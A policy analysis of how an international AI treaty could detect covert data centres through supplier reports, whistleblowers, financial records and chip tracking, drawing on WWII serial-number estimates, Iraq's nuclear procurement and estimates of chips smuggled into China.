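| List of mismatches | Nobody else | Corrections to its reports | Finds only false records that contradict each other |
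| Questions to the buyer | The buyer's government | Drawings and letters, if asked | The state answers for buyer and supplier alike |
| Request for inspection | The treaty's council and the host state | Delivery records that identify the building | Works, if the monitor knows where to go |

Suppose the United States and China have signed a treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues, and South Korea has joined. A Chinese metals company orders nine transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes each from a Korean factory and says they are for an aluminium smelter. The order is about what the example site of 500,000 H100e would need if it ran on B200s.

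The Korean factory must be on a register before anyone monitoring the agreement can learn of the order. The draft treaty has no register of suppliers, but its register of chip clusters could serve as a template. Each state has 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100e, with its location and the type and number of chips, and must update the list at least every 90 days. The hard choice for a supplier register is the threshold. A threshold of 100 megavolt-amperes would cover this order but miss a site of 10,000 H100e, which an ordinary local grid connection can serve. A much lower threshold would cover thousands of firms. South Korea has to consent, because only Korean law can oblige the factory to report. China's consent isn't required, but a Chinese buyer could avoid the reporting by using a Chinese supplier.

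The factory then reports the sale, much as states already report some nuclear exports. It should also report enquiries about large orders, because buyers of big transformers usually ask several manufacturers for quotes. A company that finally buys from a factory outside the treaty may therefore have sent its specifications to factories inside it. If reports follow the 90-day schedule, monitors learn by the end of March about an order placed on January 1.

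Suppliers would have good reason to object to this step. The draft tells its inspection agency, the Coalition Technical Body, to protect commercial secrets, but also requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. A Korean manufacturer's customer list would therefore go to both governments, and some of its competitors are Chinese. Baker and colleagues describe a way to reduce this problem by running checks on computers that both sides have secured and that release only a result. They designed this for declarations by AI companies, but an order book would be much easier to check this way.

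In April the agency compares the delivery address with the declared data centres and finds no match. This is only weak evidence of a hidden project, since nearly all transformers go to places that aren't data centres. The agency therefore has to spend most of its effort looking for another explanation. Satellite images show a smelter at the address, but the agency finds no permit to enlarge it. A smelter runs on direct current, so a real extension would also need rectifiers, and no registered supplier has reported an order for any. A report of 200 chillers for the same address would make a smelter extension very unlikely.

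The order goes on the list of mismatches, which could get long. At 100 megawatts per transformer, the power stations that China connected in 2024 alone needed roughly 4,000 transformers, or about 440 orders of nine. If the agency could explain 95% of those orders from records, 22 would remain. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and these figures exclude transformers bought for factories and city substations. So the agency can only treat the list as a set of questions to follow up, starting with the orders that other evidence makes suspicious.

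Under the draft, any member state can raise a concern with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An honest metals company could settle the matter in an afternoon by producing its rectifier contract. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with questions like this, ideally through a permanent commission of experts, and only then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, or a temporary shutdown of the suspect's declared computers. If the company answers that it is replacing old equipment and wants some spares, the explanation is plausible, but nine units is a lot for that purpose.

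The United States now asks for an inspection. If the request succeeds, China must give access within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both countries must approve the inspectors. Because the site is a working metals plant, the inspectors would probably need managed access, which means the two sides agree limits in advance so that the host can protect unrelated secrets. They could see what the transformers power without learning how the company makes its alloys. Scher and colleagues say a data centre is immediately recognisable from the inside, so even a restricted visit should show whether the site contains one.

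The request may well fail, though, because the draft requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China. Read literally, that gives each of them a veto over inspections on its own soil. The draft models its procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and it should have copied that rule too. The other side could still learn something from a veto. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

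Timing is also a problem, and none of the studies addresses it. All six steps could be over by early May, four months after the order, but the transformers might not leave the factory for another year. Inspectors who arrived in May would find an old smelter and perhaps some foundations. It would be better to keep the order open, require the factory to report the delivery, and inspect when the transformers are connected and before the halls fill with chips. Detection would still be timely if the developer needs a few months to install servers and several more to train a model.

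### The same order from a Chinese factory

If the metals company buys from a state-controlled manufacturer in China, most of this procedure stops working, because the factory can leave the nine transformers out of its report. A company planning to cheat would presumably buy there from the start, since everyone would know which suppliers had to report. Monitoring by consent therefore pushes a covert project towards domestic suppliers. That has some value if those suppliers make worse products or lack capacity, as with Chinese memory chips, but almost none for transformers.

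Random checks could recover part of what is lost. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors spot-check samples of sales data, and Baker and colleagues would trace random samples of AI chips from the factory to the scrapyard. The same could be done with transformers: inspectors pick units from a year's production and ask to see each one where it stands. If they check a fraction $f$ of all units, and $k$ units feed a hidden site, the chance of picking at least one of those is about

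$$p = 1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

With nine such units among 4,000, checking 100 gives a 20% chance of finding at least one, and checking 500 gives a 70% chance. These figures hold only if the inspectors know how many units were actually produced. The product's size helps with this, because a factory would struggle to get something as big as a house past a person at the gate. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It let inspectors watch the perimeter of former missile plants and weigh or X-ray the larger vehicles coming out.

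China and the United States would both have to accept foreign inspectors at the factory gates of an ordinary industry. Neither has much reason to, since most of the product goes to wind farms and cities. A handful of chip factories is a more natural place to post inspectors, and some of the researchers would rather start there.

### The case for following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that monitors should track AI chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty, which takes this approach.

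Scher and Thiergart argue that a state could hide the data centres that matter. If developers can train one model across many sites, 100,000 H100s could be split among twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if that raised the cost by 30%, a government could easily pay. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 existing data centres have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more. Liquid cooling might reveal some AI sites, but some H100s are air-cooled, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the difference. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, and at that rate the same computing would need only a quarter of the power after three years.

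They also think buildings are the wrong thing to search for. In 2024, over 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. A rule covering every site above 5 megawatts would include hundreds or thousands of data centres, some of which run classified government networks. States would resist inspections, and inspectors who did get in would still have to look for AI chips.

Chips come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories. The draft treaty would monitor chips from fabrication at these factories, through packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared site. An owner who wanted to move them would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

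This is a strong case, and its first part applies to equipment suppliers as much as to satellites. A site that draws 6 megawatts does not need a large transformer, so the procedure above would never detect it.

The main reply is that chip tracking only covers the chips that inspectors know about when it begins. Scher and Thiergart accept that somebody must first locate the existing chips, and urge governments to start early for this reason. Baker and colleagues call the existing stock a challenge for chip tracking. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025, and the example site's full chip count falls within that range. A government that sets chips aside before it signs never has to buy or declare them afterwards, so a monitor can only find the building, power, cooling and staff needed to run them.

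Comparing old sales records with declared chips might show that half a million chips were missing, but not where they were. An unexplained transformer order gives an address but is weak grounds for an accusation. Together, the two findings would justify an inspection that neither could justify alone. Scher and Thiergart write that agreements would benefit from monitoring both construction and chips, but that watching data centres may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat, as in domestic regulation.

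It is harder to say how long the gap lasts. AI chips typically last a few years, so a stock hidden before the treaty would wear out while inspectors tracked its replacements. That makes supplier monitoring most valuable in an agreement's early years. But Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. Unless the agreement also slows research, old hidden chips could become more dangerous before they fail. A government that hid chips in advance could also store transformers and cooling units, and scatter them among small sites. In that case, its staff and contractors would be the most promising remaining source of information.

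### Whistleblowers at supplier firms

The draft treaty explicitly protects suppliers and contractors, as well as employees, who report a violation. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting, forbids states from dismissing or prosecuting them, and offers asylum to them and their families. Baker and colleagues' list of people who might know about an undeclared site includes AI engineers and officials, as well as the staff of firms that supply equipment and energy, construction and maintenance workers, and those who handle purchasing, accounts and contracts.

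Most of these people would know only a small part of the project. Baker and colleagues sensibly propose that the monitor show an employee the official declaration for the work she did, or ask her for details that should match it. A cooling engineer could then reveal a discrepancy without knowing that she had worked on a secret AI project, for example by saying that she installed forty units in a building that the declaration describes as a warehouse.

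An engineer who knows about a hidden project also needs a safe way to report it. Encrypted messages don't help much if her government has compromised her computer or put a camera behind her. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that relevant employees visit an office that the monitor has secured, at regular intervals and for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out for having talked. They accept that this is impractical for whole companies the size of TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. It does look manageable for the commissioning engineers of a few specialised contractors. If the contractor is Chinese, China has to agree to the visits and say truthfully who worked where. If it sent other people in place of the real engineers, any of them could report the deception.

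Money might also persuade people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and paid out $600 million in 2023. Wasil and colleagues describe three informants who shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. Members of a treaty would have to fund rewards another way, because a state caught cheating is unlikely to pay a fine. Scher and colleagues worry that rewards would look like paying citizens to betray their country. Rewards could also encourage false accusations, a risk Baker and colleagues would limit by paying only for claims that someone else can confirm.

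Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers "very useful" to foreign monitors at every cluster size. They reason that states would only sign such a treaty if fear of AI were widespread, and that some people inside a secret project would share that fear. Baker and colleagues are less confident, because a determined state could choose loyal people and tell each of them very little. The American cases are not enough to settle the disagreement, because those informants reported companies to their own government and had its courts to protect them. Supplier staff in third countries are closer to the American informants' position. For example, a Korean engineer who reports a Chinese customer risks her job, which the treaty could protect.

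### Borrowing from money-laundering controls

A buyer's payments also leave records at banks. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to known chip makers, and compare both with customs data. The proposal is modelled on suspicious activity reports, which American banks must file with the Treasury's financial crimes unit when a transaction looks wrong. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

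A bank knows much less about a purchase than the supplier does. It would know that a metals company had paid a transformer factory, but such payments are routine. To judge whether the purchase was unusual, the bank would need the number of transformers and the delivery address, which are in the factory's report. Payments to an AI chip maker are easier to interpret because AI chips have few other uses.

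A more ambitious version would borrow the investigators' methods as well as the banks' reports. Analysts would combine company registers, customs records, building permits, grid applications and job advertisements, then look for links between buyers that appear unrelated. This could expose a buyer who uses a different front company for each supplier. For example, analysts might find that the owner of the metals company also controls a property firm that has just ordered 200 chillers. Suppliers could help by checking who really owns a buyer before accepting a large order, as banks do with new customers.

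The wider scheme is only a sketch so far, and it would share the weaknesses of the financial monitoring it copies. Banks report many innocent payments because they fear penalties for missing a suspicious one, and transformer makers facing similar penalties would also report many innocent sales. Wasil and colleagues name shell companies as the obvious way to evade financial monitoring, and ownership searches fail where company registers are closed or inaccurate. Baker and colleagues also propose auditing whether an organisation's cash flows add up. They note that accountants can forge documents, but that forgery is riskier when a colleague might report it.

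As with the transformers, consent matters for monitoring payments. A bank in Seoul or New York can report a payment without Beijing's consent. But if a Chinese state company buys Chinese transformers through a Chinese state bank, any report goes to an office that answers to the government under suspicion.

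## What procurement evidence revealed and missed in past weapons programmes

Nobody has yet tried these schemes on AI, but governments have judged foreign weapons programmes by their parts and purchases since the Second World War. In a few cases, the facts later became known. After Germany and Iraq lost wars, the victors could read their files and question their engineers.

### Counting German tanks by their markings

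German manufacturers marked much of what they made with a name, date and serial number so that the army could trace faulty parts and order spares. In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began using these markings on captured equipment to estimate how much German industry was producing. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the method and compares its results with German records.

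Suppose a factory numbers its gearboxes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures five at random, numbered 12, 47, 88, 131 and 170. The factory has made at least 170. The analysts haven't seen 165 of the numbers up to 170, and these fall into five gaps averaging 33. There is probably a similar gap above the highest number, so the best estimate of the total is 170 + 33 = 203. For $k$ parts with a highest number of $m$, the estimate is

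$$\hat N = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1.$$

With five gearboxes, this estimate is typically off by about 34, and the analysts could be 95% confident only that the total is between 170 and about 310. The typical error falls to about 4% with 25 gearboxes.

The analysts reasoned this way just before D-Day, when the Allies heard rumours that Germany was building large numbers of its new Panther tank. They had two captured Panthers, and the rubber tyre on each wheel carried the number of the mould it came from. One maker's highest number was 77 and the average gap between its numbers was about 3, so it had about 80 moulds. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could turn out. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, when the actual figure was 276.

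For tanks in general, Ruggles and Brodie compare three monthly estimates with the figures that American and British intelligence agencies accepted in August 1942.

| Month | Output in German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Figure the agencies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The accepted estimates were at least four times too high in every case. Analysts had plenty of reports from agents and prisoners, but these contradicted each other so badly that they could support almost any output figure for any factory. The analysts therefore relied on what seemed reasonable to them. Other methods also overestimated German tyre production, putting it at 900,000 to 1.2 million a month. The estimate from tyre markings was 175,500, close to the figure of about 186,000 in the records.

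Real numbering was messier than the gearbox example. Tank makers received blocks of 100 chassis numbers and often left a block unfinished when they changed the design. The analysts noticed that too many numbers came from the early part of a block (37% of the Mark I numbers fell in the first quarter and 18% in the last) and corrected for it. German manufacturers later replaced their names with three-letter codes, but Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off its old plates and stamped the code on them, so the plates were easy to recognise.

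The method's failures are more relevant to AI suppliers. The analysts estimated from component counts that Germany had produced 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. Germany had probably finished no more than 6,000, because the assembly plants ran short of sheet metal. A monitor who inferred a finished data centre from its electrical transformers would make the same mistake if the chips never arrived.

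For assault guns, the estimates were 71% too low in 1942 and 62% too low in 1943, mainly because the field teams rarely recorded the guns' markings. Ruggles and Brodie mention one collector who was known for favouring Panther tanks. The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 670, when Germany had built 1,900. Many of the missing rockets were test models that Germany had numbered separately and used up at home. Later V-2 estimates covered only the rockets fired at England and Belgium, and were never more than 17% out.

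The V-2 case shows that the technique can measure a programme only if outsiders already know about it and can obtain its products. A covert project's chips stay in the building, so outsiders cannot obtain them.

### What Iraq bought before 1991

When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Iraq had been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks those states' nuclear material, had been inspecting Iraq's declared reactors.

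In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay write that the programme cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years. It employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Both men took part in the inspections, which found that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

Iraq planned to produce most of that material with calutrons. These machines send charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply and so separates out the kind a bomb needs. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s, and designs were in the open literature. The Los Angeles Times (1991) commented that Iraq had chosen this method instead of trying to evade export controls on more exotic technology.

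Calutrons need huge magnets. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron cores from a European foundry as rough castings, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops machined them to the final shape. The finished magnets were about 5.5 metres across and weighed over 50 tons. A Yugoslav firm built the main plant at Tarmiya, near Baghdad, to an Iraqi design, and Iraq then copied it at a second site without the firm. Tarmiya had its own 175-megawatt substation, with about the same capacity as the power supply at Huawei's Horinger data centre, and rows of one-megawatt transformers beside the main hall.

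Iraq was also working on gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at very high speed. For these it needed goods that Western governments did control, such as a special steel for rotors and the machines that shape it. Davis and Kay say it obtained these easily from various Western suppliers. It also bought enough aluminium tubing for 2,500 centrifuge housings. Some of the machines came with fittings that had no plausible use except in centrifuge work, and the eighth UN inspection report concluded that the middlemen, at least, must have known who the customer was.

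Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, reconstructs several of these deals, and in each of them somebody at the supplier had something odd to report:

- H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people with annual sales of about one million marks, won a contract worth 27.4 million for machines to make missile parts. When banks refused to lend it the working capital, Iraq provided the money and took half the company. H&H later agreed to supply a machine for centrifuge rotors.
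- Twenty-two Iraqi centrifuge specialists took a course at Interatom, a German company that built centrifuge plants. They asked for training in a pressure range that Interatom didn't work with, then pretended to be disappointed and settled for the range they had wanted all along. One suspicious Interatom official did raise the sensitive questions his visitors were asking, but he raised them with one of the Iraqi leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.
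- Iraq asked two German companies, Degussa and Leybold, to bid for a foundry that would supposedly process tungsten. Khidir Hamza, who led the Iraqi delegation, recalled that the companies said openly that they knew the equipment wasn't for peaceful purposes, and even helped with the cover story. Iraq finally declined their bid of about $120 million.

The procurement evidence existed, and some of it was glaring, but it was spread across a foundry, a builder, several machine-tool makers and a training department in different countries. None of these organisations could see the others' orders.

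Intelligence agencies might have inferred the programme from Iraq's purchases, but they weren't looking for calutrons. Experts considered the technology obsolete, and some had trouble believing that Iraq relied on it even after inspectors began to find the evidence. Export controls didn't help, because almost everything in a calutron is ordinary laboratory or industrial equipment that requires no licence. Davis and Kay leave open whether the sheer quantities Iraq bought should have aroused suspicion.

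The IAEA was also badly placed to notice. Its inspectors checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and its directors refused on principle to work with intelligence agencies. The agency could demand special inspections at other sites but had never done so, and no government had asked for one in Iraq. Davis and Kay add that American sympathy for Iraq during its war with Iran may have helped Baghdad.

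In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. They treated their failure to detect one as evidence that none existed. The discovery of the Tarmiya plant owed little to suppliers. An American plane diverted from another mission, which could easily have missed the site, hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then spotted hundreds of people carrying out equipment. A defector who said he had been an electrical engineer on the project later helped inspectors understand what the plant was for. In September 1991, inspectors still had not found some of the foreign-made calutron parts, according to a list in the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

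Supplier controls made Iraq fear exposure through its suppliers, which influenced what it built and whom it bought from but didn't stop the programme. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had dropped another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because they didn't think they could buy the equipment without attracting attention. Degussa and Leybold were so willing to help that Hamza's team wondered whether the companies were spying for Western intelligence. A covert AI project under similar pressure might settle for weaker chips or smaller sites.

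### The aluminium tubes

After 1991, American analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and they obtained samples when authorities abroad seized a shipment. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) decided the tubes were most likely centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought Iraq wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

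Each feature of Iraq's tube orders was consistent with use in either centrifuges or rockets. ISIS (2003), a Washington research institute that studies nuclear proliferation, describes how the disagreement over the tubes' purpose hardened. The CIA inferred from the size of the orders that Iraq was planning a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. Specialists at the national laboratories and the IAEA doubted this, and especially criticised the CIA's claim that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets.

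| Feature | As evidence of centrifuges | As evidence of rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for a rotor | Many countries use it in rockets, and Iraq had declared such use in 1996 |
| Dimensions | Could enrich uranium, though poorly | Identical to those of Iraq's existing rocket |
| Precision | Stricter than a simple rocket seemed to need | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had required |
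| Quantity | Enough for an enormous enrichment plant | More than any covert enrichment programme had ever used |
| Price | Suspiciously high | Lower than an American manufacturer's quote |
| Secrecy | Iraq's talk of rockets was a cover story | Iraq made little effort to hide the purchase |

The right-hand column is clearly better on alloy and dimensions, and the facts behind it were available at the time. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's measurements within the government in August 2001. The two main rocket analysts at the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose opinion gave the CIA much of its confidence, said afterwards that they hadn't known the measurements. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.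 Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the Energy Department's analysts as right but effectively shut out of the process.

That same month the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said publicly that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Carnegie Endowment (2005), citing New York Times reporting, says her staff had heard months earlier that the government's nuclear experts thought otherwise.

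The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement by the American agencies, called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Energy Department dissented about the tubes but agreed that the programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both points. Its reasons, which the Carnegie Endowment reprints, included the very large quantities and an "atypical lack of attention to operational security" in the buying. The lack of secrecy was a sensible reason for doubt but not a decisive one, since Iraq had also bought its calutron magnets with little secrecy, in the name of its electricity company.

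Inspectors had meanwhile returned to Iraq. In February 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iraq was making such rockets, but was still asking why Iraq had demanded such precise tubes. On March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA reported that it had reviewed documents, visited the sites and found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, three months of inspections had also produced no plausible sign of a revived weapons programme.

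The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, agreed with the IAEA. It found no sign of a centrifuge designed around the tubes and no attempt to rebuild the weapons programme after 1991. It also found a plausible reason why the tubes' specifications were so tight. The rockets were inaccurate, a feared senior official wanted quick results, and the engineers tightened the specifications without working out whether that would help. Outsiders could not have learned this from purchase orders. The Senate Intelligence Committee later called the army centre's work on the tubes a "serious lapse".

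By then the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to refute, because some analysts took evidence for rockets as proof of how well Iraq was hiding its centrifuges. Iraq really had deceived them in 1991, and that intelligence failure helped cause this one by teaching them to expect concealment.

The case shows a limit of combining orders to find covert projects. In 2002 the agencies combined the orders with reports that Iraq was also seeking magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, and was bringing its old nuclear scientists back together. All of this fitted a centrifuge programme, but it also fitted missile work and ordinary industry. Combining purchases helps only if the combination would be unlikely under the innocent explanation, as with a smelter that buys 200 chillers. Magnets and machine tools are not an unlikely combination in a country that builds missiles.

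### How the IAEA changed its methods

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly checked that states' declarations were correct. Since then it has also tried to check that they are complete, which is much harder. Its main legal tool is the Additional Protocol, which states can sign in addition to their ordinary inspection agreements. A state with a protocol must report the manufacture of certain sensitive equipment on its territory, exports of listed equipment and materials, and, if the IAEA asks, imports of those items. The agency can then compare the exporting government's reports with the importing government's. The protocol also gives inspectors access to more places.

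In *Unfair Trade*, Tarvainen (2009), who headed the IAEA unit that analyses nuclear trade, explains that government reports can miss trade because a government may not know what passes through its free-trade zones, and one that is itself breaking the rules will not report it. Libya's secret programme, which became public in December 2003, had bought its equipment through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Tarvainen says the IAEA had picked up weak signs in Libya beforehand but didn't know whether they were important.

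The IAEA set up his unit in November 2004 to bring together everything it knew about procurement networks. Its secretariat also proposed that the governing board ask all member states for information on exports, refused export licences and enquiries from would-be buyers. The committee that considered this could not agree on a recommendation. Separately, the General Conference, the assembly of the agency's member states, had called on states to cooperate on procurement information. In 2006 the agency began asking states for it individually. It had approached about 20 by the end of 2007, and several were passing on details of enquiries their companies had received but not filled.

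These unfilled enquiries are probably the closest precedent for requiring transformer factories to report large enquiries as well as sales. A firm that refuses to sell still has the enquiry letter, with the specifications and a return address. Marinova (2014), also of the IAEA, says participating states hand over complete original details of such enquiries. The arrangement is voluntary, so it works best in countries whose governments and companies already want to help.

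According to the IAEA, its trade analysts then look for inconsistencies in the quantities and types of equipment, the dates and places of transactions, the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients, and the descriptions of nuclear facilities. If something suggests an undeclared transfer, the agency raises it with the state. This is mostly ordinary clerical work, and an agency that monitored AI suppliers could copy it almost unchanged.

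### Concluding that nothing is hidden

The IAEA states publicly that some countries have no undeclared nuclear material, which is further than most intelligence agencies would go. It calls this the "broader conclusion" and has to re-evaluate each country every year to renew it. Inspectors check that declared material is where it should be. Analysts compare the state's declarations with its industry, its trade and whatever else the agency has learned, and ask the government to explain anything that doesn't fit. If no sign of diversion or undeclared activity remains, the agency concludes that all of the country's nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities".

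The IAEA's results for 2024, the latest available here, cover 137 states with both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. In its August 2025 report, the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about states that still use an outdated version of the agreement for countries with very little nuclear material.

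So an international body can reach a finding of absence that governments accept as useful. But the finding depends on the state's cooperation, a legal right of access and years of knowledge about the country, as well as supplier information. Nobody has shown that supplier information alone could support such a finding, and Iraq before 1991 suggests that it couldn't.

### What carries over to AI

Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI researchers mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons under rules they negotiate for each treaty. A US–Chinese limit on AI would be closer to arms control. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and neither has the kind of full inspection agreement that the IAEA needs to reach its broader conclusion that a country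 is hiding nothing. The IAEA has therefore never had to reach that conclusion about either of the two countries that matter most for AI. Panda and McKeon also think that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI.

The serial-number method might also work for AI chips. Inspectors could read the numbers on declared chips without having to find the hidden ones. Suppose a factory reports making a million chips of one model, numbered in sequence, and inspectors find numbers running up to 1.5 million in declared data centres. Either the factory has skipped half a million numbers or somebody has half a million chips elsewhere. This check doesn't depend on honest sales records, so it would be useful when the suspected state controls the factory. The state could defeat it by numbering chips at random or by giving the hidden ones a separate series, as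 Germany did with its test rockets. An agreement would have to set numbering rules and let inspectors watch the factory follow them.

Inspection should also settle a dispute about an AI project faster. American agencies had the aluminium tubes for well over a year and still couldn't agree on what they were for. A hall full of AI chips is hard to mistake for anything else, although its owner may dispute what the chips have been used for. But if inspectors arrive after the work has stopped, they may find less evidence than they would at a nuclear site. Enriched uranium leaves particles that they can pick up with a cloth, sometimes years later, whereas an AI facility whose owner has removed the chips leaves only a well-cooled building with a large power supply.

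Speed is also a problem. The IAEA can take years to evaluate a state because a nuclear programme takes years to build, but the hidden AI facility described earlier needs perhaps six months of training once it's running. An annual conclusion would often come too late to count as timely detection, so monitors would have to keep watching suppliers between reviews. The IAEA's finances are discouraging. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* reports that Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, said in 2026 that its verification work had never been more "financially strained".

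The biggest difference is that AI hardware has many more lawful buyers than centrifuge parts do. Few firms have a lawful use for a centrifuge rotor, so a supplier has good reason to suspect an enquiry from an unknown trading company. The most advanced AI chips, the memory stacked beside them and the equipment for making both could come under similar controls, though even these have thousands of lawful buyers. Almost all buyers of transformers, chillers and generators are innocent. A reporting scheme modelled on the IAEA's would therefore collect mostly reports of purchases unrelated to hidden AI projects, much like the aluminium tubes that Iraq bought for rockets rather than centrifuges. Analysts would need to rule these out before their governments acted.

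## What investigations of smuggled chips and unannounced data centres have found

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China, and it refuses applications by default. Chinese buyers have obtained the chips anyway, and officials, journalists and researchers have been trying to work out how many and by what routes. Their search is the nearest thing to a real test of whether outsiders can find hidden AI hardware through the firms that sell it. Unlike people running a covert project, though, Chinese owners have had little reason to keep the chips out of Chinese records, because the American rules apply to exporters and selling restricted chips inside China is legal. This difference affects nearly all the evidence.

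### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and more than the 500,000 H100e at the example site. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged diversion, and the rest of the estimate is inferred.

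Epoch AI makes the estimate twice, once from each end of the trade. At the export end it starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. The list adds up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of it. In simplified form, the total is then

$$N = \frac{A\,q}{d},$$

where $A$ is the alleged amount, $q$ is the share of it that really reached China, and $d$ is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Allegations can be false, and some diverted chips may have stopped in a third country, so $q$ is below one. For $d$, Epoch AI uses a middle value of 25%. It leans on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and reasons that catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

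The full model repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain quantity, and its median result for this side is 530,000 H100e. This implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips, less than half the list, were real and arrived. With that number held fixed, changing only the detection rate changes the total substantially.

| Share of smuggling that came to light | Implied total (H100e) |
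|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

Epoch AI puts the detection rate at 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a footnote. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, and doing so would require knowing the total. Epoch AI says the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between the extremes.

At the Chinese end, the estimate multiplies the number of dealers by what each one sells. The number of dealers is based on news reports. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for bigger dealers in the months of 2025 when the US government blocked exports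 of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It then scales the result up to include buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that dealers handle 57 to 96% of the trade. This method gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Two different kinds of evidence give similar estimates, which is somewhat reassuring, but each estimate's range spans a factor of about nine or ten, so the ranges were almost certain to overlap. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which narrows the range and raises its lower end to 290,000, above that of either estimate alone. This is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, and both estimates depend a good deal on what the same few newspapers happened to find.

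ChinaTalk's estimate of the smuggled total is lower, at 452,000 H100e, but well within Epoch AI's range. The two estimates are related because both draw on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk started from the center's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on the same work. ChinaTalk raised its country-wide estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after American prosecutors announced a single indictment in the Supermicro case.

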